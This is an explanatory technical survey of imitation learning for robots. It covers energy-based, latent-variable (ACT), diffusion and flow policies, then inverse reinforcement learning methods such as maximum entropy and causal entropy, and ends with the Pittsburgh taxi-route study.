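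### Scoring actions with an energy function

The implicit policies of Florence and colleagues take both an observation and a possible action as input, and output a single number, the energy $E(o,a)$. Low energy means that the action is a good match for the expert's behaviour. The energies define a distribution,

$$p(a\mid o) = \frac{e^{-E(o,a)}}{Z(o)}, \qquad Z(o)=\int e^{-E(o,a')}\,da' .$$

Log loss requires $Z(o)$, an integral over every possible action, which is usually impossible to calculate. Training therefore uses a multiple-choice problem instead. The network scores the expert's action $a$ and a set of randomly generated alternatives $\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_M$, and the loss is

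$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(o,a)}}{e^{-E(o,a)}+\sum_{j} e^{-E(o,\tilde a_j)}} .$$

To act, the policy searches for the action with the lowest energy. In the obstacle example, the energy would be low at −1 and +1 and high in between. The lowest-energy action can also jump between values as the observation changes, even though the energy changes smoothly.

Florence and colleagues compared these policies with regression on a real robot arm that pushed blocks, running 60 trials per method on each task.

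| Task | Implicit policy | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Push the red block into place, then the green one | 85% | 35% |
| Push both blocks into place in any order | 88% | 55% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm of clearance | 83% | 7% |
| Sort eight blocks by colour | 48% | 20% |

The advantage was larger when the order was fixed than when it was free, and largest for the precise insertion. This suggests that the advantage did not come mainly from having several valid orders. Florence and colleagues point to the abrupt changes of action that insertion requires, where the robot has to nudge the block enough but not too far. The two pushing tasks are only roughly comparable, because the free-order task had over four times as many demonstrations.

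Implicit policies were hard to train. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffusion Policy* that the training loss fell smoothly while the policy's predictions of the training actions did not improve, and that success rates varied widely from one checkpoint to the next. They attribute this to the random alternatives, which give a poor estimate of $Z(o)$.

### Latent variables and ACT

A latent-variable policy has an extra input $z$ that the demonstrations don't record. Its action is $a=f(o,z)$, so different values of $z$ can produce different actions for the same observation $o$. The best-known example is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* for a pair of inexpensive robot arms.

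During training, a second network, the encoder, looks at the expert's next 100 actions and outputs a distribution $q(z\mid a,o)$. The policy receives a sample from this distribution and tries to reproduce the actions. The loss is

$$\text{mean absolute error of the actions} \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid a,o)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The second term keeps the encoder's output close to a standard normal distribution, and $\beta$ sets how strictly. Without this term, the encoder could pass the expert's action straight to the policy. That would be useless when the robot acts on its own, because there are no expert actions to encode.

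When ACT controls the robot, it always sets $z$ to zero, so the policy is deterministic in use despite being trained as a generative model.

Zhao and colleagues trained ACT on six real tasks, most of them with 50 demonstrations, or roughly ten minutes of data per task. It succeeded 96% of the time at inserting a battery, 92% at putting a shoe on a dummy foot and 20% at threading a cable tie. The earlier methods they tried never completed any of the six tasks. Zhao and colleagues also reported that the encoder was essential for learning from human demonstrations. Without it, average success on two simulated tasks fell from 35.3% to 2%.

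Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated this comparison with the original code and did not find the drop. Over ten pairs of training runs with the original images, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). In an earlier test with re-encoded images, the policy succeeded 45% of the time without the encoder and 26% with it. The cause of the original 2% remains unknown, partly because Zhao and colleagues did not report how long they trained the policies in that comparison.

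Kang also found that at ACT's default setting of $\beta=10$, replacing the encoder's $z$ with zero barely changed the error in the predicted actions. This is because using $z$ to tell two equally common options apart takes $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats of information, which adds 6.9 to the loss when multiplied by $\beta$. The average action error in Kang's models was only about 0.09, so even perfect predictions would reduce the loss by far less than that.

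Datres and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Let $\mathcal L_0$ be the loss of a policy that ignores $z$. The best policy's total loss can't be higher than $\mathcal L_0$, and its action error can't be negative, so $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\le\mathcal L_0$. If $z$ has to identify which of $K$ equally common options the expert chose, the KL term is at least $\ln K$. This requires

$$\beta \le \frac{\mathcal L_0}{\ln K}.$$

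With $\mathcal L_0=0.09$ and two options, $\beta$ can be at most 0.13. Stronger regularisation removes the options from $z$, regardless of the network or the amount of data.

A smaller $\beta$ does not guarantee success. Kang generated demonstrations in which a coin toss decided whether the robot handed over a cube high or low. At $\beta=0.001$, the encoder's $z$ still helped little. At $\beta=0.00001$, it cut the action error early in the run by more than 75%, but the resulting policies succeeded less often than policies without an encoder. One likely reason is that the policy had come to depend on $z$, which ACT sets to zero after training. Sampling $z$ at random instead may not solve this, because with weak regularisation the values the encoder produces during training can differ from those sampled afterwards.

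### Diffusion and flow policies

To train a diffusion policy, Chi and colleagues add a random amount of noise to each of the expert's action sequences, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the observation. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

The policy subtracts the predicted noise because the action's log probability rises fastest in the opposite direction. In energy-function notation, that direction is $-\nabla_a E(o,a)$. It doesn't depend on $Z(o)$, because $Z(o)$ is the same for every action, so training needs no random alternatives.

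Flow policies work on the same principle with simpler equations. Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a recorded observation $o$ and action $a$, and draw noise $z$ from a standard bell curve.
2. Pick a time $t$ between 0 and 1 at random, and mix the two: $x_t=(1-t)z+ta$.
3. Train the network $b$ to predict the velocity $a-z$ from $x_t$, $t$ and $o$, using squared error.

To act, the policy draws new noise as its starting point $x$ and updates it $N$ times:

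$$x \leftarrow x+\frac1N\,b(x,t,o), \qquad t=0,\tfrac1N,\tfrac2N,\dots,\tfrac{N-1}{N}.$$

The final $x$ is the action.

Since the network trains on squared error, it still learns an average, but it is an average of *velocities* at a particular point $x$ and time $t$. As $t$ grows, the position of $x$ reveals more about which action it is heading for. In the obstacle example, the velocity at $x$ is $(a-x)/(1-t)$ for whichever action $a$ the mixture contains. Averaging over the two possible actions gives

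$$b(x,t)=\frac{\tanh\!\big(tx/(1-t)^2\big)-x}{1-t}.$$

At $t=0$, the hyperbolic tangent is zero, so every starting point moves towards the average action, 0. Later the paths separate. Starting from $z=0.5$ and taking five steps, $x$ goes through

$$0.50 \to 0.40 \to 0.33 \to 0.34 \to 0.60 \to 1.00 .$$

Starting from −0.5 leads to −1.00 in the same way. The different outcomes come entirely from the random starting point, as Jia, An and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *MARS Policy*.

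The number of steps matters a great deal. The table shows how often the vehicle would crash if the network had learned $b$ perfectly.

| Steps | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 9 | 0.03% |

With a single denoising step, the policy outputs the average action, as regression does. More steps take more time, which matters when a robot has to react quickly. Chi and colleagues reduced their diffusion policy to ten steps at run time, which took a tenth of a second.

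### The early results and the first explanation

Chi and colleagues reported in 2023 that Diffusion Policy beat the best earlier methods by an average of 46.9% across 15 tasks from four benchmarks. In Franka Kitchen, the simulated set of household chores, it completed at least four chores in up to 99% of runs, while the Behavior Transformer did so in 44%. When a real robot had to push a T-shaped block, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 20% for the best mixture policy and none for the implicit policies.

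The popular explanation was that these policies capture multimodal data. In the simulated version of the block task, the diffusion policy went round each side of the block about equally often and kept to the side it had chosen. The mixture and implicit policies favoured one side, and the Behavior Transformer switched between the two.

Chi and colleagues also credited stable training and the prediction of whole action sequences. Their benchmark comparisons could not separate these causes, because the rival methods used different networks and often predicted one action at a time. The benchmarks also lacked the most relevant comparison, a regression policy with the same network and the same action sequences.

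### Testing the explanation

Pan and colleagues made that comparison in December 2025. They turned each flow policy into a regression policy by fixing its noise and time inputs at zero and training it to output the action directly. Regression roughly matched flow on most of the 28 benchmarks, except on a few high-precision tasks, and averaging 64 samples from a flow policy barely reduced its success. The two methods also performed similarly with $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot model. After further training on the whole LIBERO collection, its flow version succeeded 81.6% of the time on the subset of long tasks, compared with 78.0% for its regression version.

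Their Tool-Hang experiment with a deterministic expert is harder to interpret.

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from people | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| New, from a deterministic policy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Removing variation from the human data narrowed the gap between regression and flow. Half of the narrowing came from regression doing better, as expected if the variation had been holding it back. The other half came from flow doing worse, which the removal of harmful variation can't explain.

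The new data also differed because the expert was itself a trained flow policy. Its movements may have been smoother than a person's and may have included its own mistakes. Such an expert might also be easier for another flow policy to copy, which could account for some of the remaining 0.08. So variation may explain up to about six points of the original 20-point gap, but the experiment doesn't establish the exact share.

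Pan and colleagues also tested whether flow policies can change their actions more sharply as the observation changes, since they run the network several times. They proved that this ability is limited if the actions for each observation form a single cluster. If the network's velocity changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the observation, the final action changes by at most

$$L\sqrt{1+1/\kappa},$$

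where $\kappa$ is larger for more tightly clustered actions. In their measurements, regression policies were in fact the more sensitive ones. On the block-pushing task, their actions changed about twice as much as those of flow policies for the same small change in the observation.

### A two-step alternative

To find out what did cause the advantage, Pan and colleagues built simpler policies with only some of the features of flow. The most successful was the **minimal iterative policy** (MIP), which makes a first guess and then refines it. A single network $\pi$ learns both steps by minimising

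$$\mathbb E\Big[\lVert \pi(o,0,0)-a\rVert^2+\lVert \pi(o,\;0.9a+0.1z,\;0.9)-a\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary regression. In the second, the network receives a slightly noisy version of the expert's action and has to recover the original. In use, the policy adds no noise:

$$\hat a_0=\pi(o,0,0), \qquad \hat a=\pi(o,\,0.9\hat a_0,\,0.9).$$

MIP performed about as well as flow, with two runs of the network instead of nine. On the long LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time. It needed both its second step and the noise used in training. A one-step policy trained with random noise as an extra input did no better than regression, and a two-step policy trained without noise did worse. Pan and colleagues compare the noise to disturbances during demonstrations, because it trains the second step to cope with errors in the first.

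All the methods had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, so the advantage of MIP and flow did not come from copying the expert better in familiar states. But when the researchers moved the robot slightly off the expert's path, the actions of MIP and flow stayed closer to combinations of the expert's actions in nearby states. Pan and colleagues think this matters most in precise tasks, where errors in some directions are much more harmful than in others. They do not know why refining a guess has this effect, but it is compatible with the preliminary finding of Simchowitz and colleagues that diffusion policies can limit the growth of errors even when the expert acts in only one way.

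However, MIP does not solve averaging in general. In the obstacle example, its first step outputs 0, so its second step receives 0. The second step was trained only on values close to −0.9 and +0.9, and nothing it learned favours either side, so it could easily leave the vehicle on course for the obstacle.

### Why smooth samplers produce invalid actions

Flow and diffusion policies can represent several options, but they must also produce the actions between them. These policies map nearby noise values to nearby actions, so as the noise changes gradually from values that produce −1 to values that produce +1, the action must pass through every value in between.

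Suppose changing the noise by 1 changes the action by at most $L$. The obstacle is 1 wide, so the noise has to change by at least $1/L$ to move the action from one side to the other, and the noise values in between cause a crash. If the two sides are equally likely, these values lie in the middle of the bell curve, where they are most common. The crash rate is then at least 38% with $L=1$, the same as for the single Gaussian in the earlier example, at least 4% with $L=10$, and at least 0.4% with $L=100$.

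Datres and colleagues proved a related limit on the number of options. If the options are at least $\Delta$ apart, the number that a policy can choose with a probability above 1% is at most about

$$1+545\,\frac{L}{\Delta}.$$

This allows far more options than most tasks have, so the invalid actions between options are probably the more serious problem in practice. On their four navigation tasks, the researchers measured both the steepness of a flow policy and the invalid region between routes.

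| Valid routes | Steepness, $L/\Delta$ | Invalid part of the noise between two routes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9 | almost none | 100% |
| 4 | 17.7 | almost none | 99% |
| 16 | 2.6 | 46% | 47% |
| 16 | 1.7 | 55% | 41% |

On the last two tasks, the policy found all or nearly all of the routes and still failed more than half the time. The lack of steepness may not have caused these failures, since there were only four tasks and those with 16 routes were also harder in other ways. But the results fit the theory, so common training methods that keep networks smooth may do harm here. Steepness here means how fast the action changes with the noise, not with the observation, so a policy can separate its options sharply without overreacting to small changes in the robot's position.

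### Where regression still fails completely

Regression matched flow policies on most benchmarks, yet it failed every run on the navigation tasks and every attempt at grasping tissue. These results are compatible because, in the tasks where regression failed, the demonstrations were split about evenly between different actions for nearly identical observations, and the average of those actions was not a valid action. Standard benchmarks seldom combine these conditions.

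Averaging many samples from a trained flow policy is an easy way to check for the problem on a new task. If the success rate drops sharply, the policy depends on keeping several options apart. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive, because the flow policy may have lost some options in training. Jia and colleagues observed this on real robots, where their flow policies drifted towards a single option when given few demonstrations or too much training. They suspect that the networks had come to rely on small differences in the robot's starting position or the background. This resembles Pan and colleagues' explanation of how regression can work despite conflicting demonstrations.

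Losing an option often does no harm, since a robot usually needs only one good way to act. Lei and colleagues built a policy on this idea, in which a classifier picks the most likely of a few typical action sequences and a one-step flow model then adds the details. Always taking the most likely sequence reduces the risk of the robot switching between options from one decision to the next. The policy succeeded 72% of the time across 18 simulated tasks, compared with 51% for the best diffusion and flow policies they tested. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the sequence first.

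Simulated drivers and game opponents are the exception, because they need the expert's actual mix of behaviour and so require a generative policy.

### Noise only where it helps

MARS (Modality-Adaptive Robot Sampling), which Jia and colleagues published in May 2026, uses randomness only in the parts of a task where the expert's actions vary. For instance, a robot may have several valid paths at a junction but only one through a narrow gate. An ordinary flow policy starts from the same amount of noise in both places. In Jia and colleagues' tests, more noise slowed training, and too much lowered the success rate.

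MARS instead starts from a mixture of noise and the robot's recent actions:

$$x_0=(1-w)\cdot\text{recent actions}+w\cdot\text{noise}.$$

A small network predicts the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, for each control separately. To train this network, MARS finds moments in the demonstrations with similar recent actions and measures how much the expert's next actions differ. The loss penalises a starting point that varies less than those next actions. Other parts of the loss favour a small $w$, because recent actions are usually closer to the correct actions than noise is. The policy also takes fewer steps when $w$ is small.

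On four real tasks, including picking up a cup by its handle or rim, MARS took about 5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 28 for an ordinary flow policy. It improved the average success rate by 16.7% and still picked up the cup both ways. The evidence on success is limited because each method had only ten attempts on at least two of the tasks.

MARS also measures variation imperfectly, because it compares moments with similar recent actions even if the camera images are quite different. If the expert goes left in one scene and right in another because the obstacle has moved, MARS counts this as variation and may add noise where the image already determines the right action.

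## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring the expert's reward

The policies described so far copy the expert's actions, either as single values or as distributions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward behind those actions. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and works out how to behave.

Inverse reinforcement learning is older than DAgger, so it did not begin as a response to DAgger's limits. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control system is optimal, an early form of the problem. Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, about ten years before DAgger. Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)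 treats the two together.

### Why researchers wanted the reward

One of the two motives Ng and Russell gave was scientific. They wanted to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is pursuing. Biomechanics already had examples of simple rewards that explain complicated behaviour. One theory holds that primates move their limbs so as to keep changes in acceleration small.

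The other motive was to teach machines skills by demonstration, an idea Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that reinforcement learning assumes the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", so learning the reward seemed natural. They also doubted that they could write down a reward for driving well, though both could drive.

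A commuter's reward, for example, is transferable because it still applies if a bridge closes or the office moves. A route planner can use a reward that trades travel time against tolls and difficult turns to find a new route, whereas a list of the turns the commuter makes would be useless. Slides from the University of Toronto describe a similar use with a four-legged robot. Researchers labelled about 20 good foot placements and a path for the body on one simple board, learned a reward from these labels, and used it to plan paths across other terrain.

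The weaknesses of copying actions gradually became part of the case for inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng observed that most earlier methods learned a direct mapping from states to actions, but their explicit objection was to replaying an expert's recorded path, which fails on a highway because the traffic differs each time. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues set out to handle noisy and imperfect experts, but noise was then mainly a problem for earlier methods of inferring rewards. Compounding error became a central argument against copying actions only in 2016, with Ho and Ermon.

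### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write $R$ for the list of rewards. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. To keep the notation simple, label the expert's action in every state $a_1$. The value of following the expert then satisfies

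$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R .$$

The expert is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives from the standard equations for an optimal policy. This means that $P_{a_1}V \ge P_aV$ in every state, or

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a .$$

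With the expert's actions and the transition probabilities known, these are linear inequalities in the unknown $R$. They are usually easy to satisfy. For example, suppose there are two places, home and work, and the expert always goes to work and stays there. The inequalities then reduce to

$$R_{\text{work}} \ge R_{\text{home}} .$$

Rewards of 1 and 0 fit the expert's behavior, as do 100 and −3, or 0 and 0. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy, including the expert's, optimal in any task.

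*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward. One such reward gives 0 for any action the policy might take and −1 for any other. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one under this reward. But this reward only restates the policy, so it is no more compact or transferable than a record of the actions.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying all rewards by ten never changes the best policy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that other differences in reward do change it, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. A commuter who always takes the motorway could be doing so because it is fast or because they like motorways. Both explanations predict the same route until roadworks slow the motorway down.

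Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, this gives 1 for work and −1 for home. They also added a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If the penalty is too strong, the best-scoring reward is again zero in every state.

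The resulting problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) addresses the same difficulty in a similar way, by choosing the reward with the largest gap between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

The optimality conditions are especially unhelpful for a random expert. If the expert sometimes goes left and sometimes right in the same state, it is optimal only if both actions are equally good. If the expert occasionally takes each possible action by mistake, in every state, it is optimal only under a reward that makes all actions equally good in every state.

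### Matching the expert's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng avoided much of the ambiguity by seeking only a policy that would do as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, without having to identify that reward.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. For driving, the features might record whether the car is in the right lane and whether it has hit something. The feature count of a run $\tau$ is the total over its steps,

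$$f(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi(s_t),$$

and $\bar f(\pi)$ is its average over the runs of policy $\pi$. (Abbeel and Ng also discount later steps.) The expected total reward is $w\cdot\bar f(\pi)$, so for any weights of length at most 1,

$$\big|\,w\cdot\bar f(\hat\pi) - w\cdot\bar f(\pi^*)\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert \bar f(\hat\pi)-\bar f(\pi^*)\rVert .$$

A learner whose feature counts are close to the expert's therefore earns almost the same reward, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a learner as follows.

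1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies, and perhaps none of them matches the expert on its own. In the earlier example, the expert passes an obstacle on the left in half of the runs and on the right in the other half. With one feature for each side, the expert's feature counts are (0.5, 0.5). A policy that always goes left has counts (1, 0), and one that always goes right has (0, 1). To match the expert, the learner tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose one of these two policies and follows it to the end, so it doesn't switch sides halfway.

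Mixing policies can also match an expert's average behaviour while imitating the expert poorly. Suppose a driver clips a kerb once in every ten runs, and the feature counts kerb strikes. Under a reward that is linear in kerb strikes, the best policy either avoids kerbs completely or hits as many as it can, say ten per run. A mixture that uses the first policy in 99% of runs and the second in 1% matches the driver's average of 0.1 strikes per run exactly, so it earns the same linear reward.

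Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations their method needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But their bound is conservative. With 15 features, it requires about 24,000 demonstrations to come within 10% of the largest possible total reward with 99% confidence.

In their experiments, the algorithm needed far less data. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with rewards in a few regions, it came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert in states it had seen and acted at random elsewhere needed many times more. This was a weak form of cloning because it could not generalise from one cell to the next. The reward learner also had the advantage of features that matched the true reward and a program that could solve the grid exactly.

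In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" style aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies visibly reproduced all five. The nasty demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time, and the policy learned from that demonstration 13%. The learned reward weight for collisions was positive for the nasty style and negative for the nice one, though Abbeel and Ng said that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. A person chose the final policy for each style by looking at the candidates.

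### Maximum entropy

Several mixtures can match the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's method had no principled way to choose among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the distribution over whole runs that has the highest entropy among those matching the expert's average feature counts. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference that the feature counts don't require.

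Suppose first that actions have certain outcomes. Writing $\bar f_E$ for the expert's average feature counts, the problem is

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)=\bar f_E,\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)=1 .$$

To solve it, attach a multiplier to each constraint, $w$ for the feature counts and $\lambda$ for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

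$$-\ln P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0 .$$

Solving for $P(\tau)$ gives

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau')} .$$

The multipliers were introduced only to enforce the match, but $w\cdot f(\tau)$ has the same form as a run's total reward. The probability of a run is therefore proportional to the exponential of its reward. Runs with equal rewards are equally likely, and a run whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Poor runs still have some probability, so the reward no longer has to be zero to explain an imperfect expert.

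The remaining task is to find the weights. The average log probability of the demonstrations is

$$\mathcal L(w) = w\cdot\bar f_E - \ln Z(w),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal L(w) = \bar f_E - \frac{1}{Z(w)}\sum_\tau f(\tau)\,e^{\,w\cdot f(\tau)} = \bar f_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau) .$$

The gradient is the difference between the expert's feature counts and the learner's. If the learner drives more motorway miles than the expert, the next update lowers the weight on motorway miles. The training objective has no local peaks where training could get stuck, and at its maximum the two sets of counts match.

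Like behaviour cloning with log loss, this method makes the recorded runs as likely as possible, but it derives all the action probabilities from a few reward weights by planning.

### The obstacle with equal rewards

Take three possible routes: left of the obstacle, right of it, and straight into it. Let the only feature be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with weight $-c$. Then

$$P(\text{left})=P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{2+e^{-c}}, \qquad P(\text{crash})=\frac{e^{-c}}{2+e^{-c}} .$$

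With $c=5$, each safe route has a probability of 49.8% and the crash has 0.3%. As $c$ grows, the probability of each safe route approaches one half. Regression steers straight ahead here because it averages the expert's actions. Maximum entropy also matches averages, but of *features*, and the expert's average number of crashes is zero.

Since the expert never crashes, the gradient for the crash weight is $0-P(\text{crash})$, which is always negative. Training therefore keeps lowering the weight and never reaches an optimum. A penalty on the weight's magnitude prevents this. If the penalty is 0.01 per unit, training settles where the crash probability is exactly 1%.

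The averaging problem returns if the features are badly chosen. Suppose the only feature is the vehicle's sideways position as it reaches the obstacle, which is −1 for left, +1 for right and 0 for the crash. The expert's average is 0. A weight of zero matches that average, so all three routes, including the crash, get a probability of one third.

The method also treats frequencies as preferences. If the expert goes left in 80% of runs and there is a feature for going left, the learned reward for left is $\ln 4\approx1.39$ higher than for right. But the expert may go left out of habit and not care about the side. To reproduce the 80/20 split, the learner has to sample from the model's distribution, because a policy that only maximises the learned reward would go left every time.

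### Routes and label bias

Real tasks have far too many runs to list. Ziebart and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities backwards from the destination. Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for an action and $s'$ the state it leads to. Define a soft value

$$\tilde V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{\,r(s,a)+\tilde V(s')},$$

starting from 0 at the destination. The probability of an action is then $e^{\,r(s,a)+\tilde V(s')-\tilde V(s)}$. A second calculation, forwards from the start, gives the expected number of visits to each state, and from these the learner's feature counts.

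Some earlier methods used a simpler rule that makes an action's probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the total reward of the *best* way to continue after that action. The two rules differ in how they treat a junction that leads to further choices.

Suppose that three routes with the same reward lead from A to B. At the first junction, one road goes directly to B and the other leads to a second junction, where it splits into two routes. The simpler rule gives each road at the first junction a probability of 50% because both are equally good. The direct route therefore gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, even though all three have the same reward. On the way back, the junctions come in a different order, and the same rule gives different probabilities. This problem is called **label bias**.

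The soft value avoids this problem because two equally good routes lie beyond the second junction, which makes the soft value there $\ln 2$ higher than that of a single route. The road to that junction therefore gets a probability of two thirds, and each of the three routes gets one third.

Label bias can also reverse the order of preference. Suppose the two routes that share a road each have a reward of 0.5 and the direct route has a reward of 0. The simpler rule gives the direct route a probability of 38% and the others 31% each, so the worst route is the most likely. Maximum entropy gives the direct route 23% and the others 38% each.

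Counting whole routes makes the predicted traffic depend on how the map is drawn. If someone redraws the map so that one of three equal routes appears as two nearly identical ones, each of the four routes gets 25%. The predicted share of traffic on that road rises from a third to a half, although drivers' preferences have not changed.

The simpler rule is also closely related to behaviour cloning. In *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009) pointed out that the rule becomes an ordinary classifier if $Q^*$ is replaced with a weighted sum of immediate features. They combined this classifier with a planner, because a classifier can handle many features but doesn't account for an action's consequences, while a planner accounts for them but becomes too slow when there are many kinds of state.

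### When outcomes are random

If actions have random outcomes, maximising the entropy of whole runs gives the wrong answer. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the sum of two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the randomness of the environment. An agent can increase the second part by choosing actions with more uncertain outcomes, so the method favours those actions.

For example, a driver can take a main road, which always takes the same time, or a road with a level crossing. The crossing is open half the time, which saves five minutes, and closed half the time, which costs five minutes. Suppose one minute is worth one unit of reward. The 2008 paper used an approximation that weights each run by its exponential reward and by the chance of its outcomes. This gives the main road a weight of $e^0=1$ and the crossing a weight of

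$$\tfrac12e^{5}+\tfrac12e^{-5}\approx 74.2 .$$

The model then predicts that almost 99% of drivers will take the crossing, even though both roads take the same time on average. If real drivers split evenly between the two roads, fitting the model to their choices would wrongly imply that they dislike the crossing as much as a delay of about 4.3 minutes.

**Causal entropy** counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, each given what the agent knows at that moment. In the calculation, this means averaging the next state's soft value over the possible outcomes *before* taking the exponential:

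$$\tilde Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[\tilde V(s')\mid s,a\big], \quad \tilde V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{\tilde Q(s,a)}, \quad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{\tilde Q(s,a)-\tilde V(s)} .$$

Each road now has a value of zero and a probability of 50%. When outcomes are certain, the average has only one term, so the two methods agree.

Gleave and Toyer describe the expert in this model as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising. The model treats the expert's odd choices as random mistakes, though some may come from information the learner lacks. The same equations work if a neural network supplies the reward, and later methods applied them to simulated robots. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps every reward that fits and gives each a probability, which represents the ambiguity more accurately but has been hard to scale beyond simple tasks.

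### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), reports more than 25 drivers. The road map had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them.

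The researchers described each route with 22 features, such as the number of miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model received the start and destination and had to predict the route.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% |
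| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based rule, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based rule, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route beats every alternative by a clear margin, but there is often no such reward when drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy did better than all the other methods by a statistically significant amount, but it beat the action-based rule, the one with label bias, by only one to three percentage points. Avoiding label bias therefore mattered less here than in the three-route example, at least for predicting a single best route.

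Most of the accuracy came from planning a sensible route to the destination. The fastest route, which requires no learning from drivers, already matched 72.4% of the distance.

A later paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, has the closest comparison with copying actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues tested models that predict the next turn directly from the current position and the destination. These models matched only about 62% of the distance. Maximum entropy, now with information about the time of day, accidents and congestion, matched 82.6%, and it got at least 90% of the route right on 61% of trips. The extra information accounts for an unknown part of that 20-point difference. But the turn-by-turn models also did ten points worse than simply predicting the fastest route, so their main weakness was probably the lack of planning.

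This is good evidence that a reward can transfer. The same weights apply to every destination, while a model that learns turns directly needs enough data for each one. However, the study doesn't show how well a machine could drive with a learned reward, because it measured how well the models predicted people and gave them a road map that showed exactly where each turn would lead.

The model can also predict a driver's destination from the route so far. If a taxi has driven west for several miles, destinations in the east become unlikely, because driving west would have been an inefficient way to reach them.

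### Learning the policy without the reward

Many of these algorithms have to solve a new reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner should recover a reward at all if the goal is only to imitate. They also argued that cloning needs large amounts of data because it fits single decisions and its errors compound, while inverse reinforcement learning avoids compounding error by evaluating whole trajectories.

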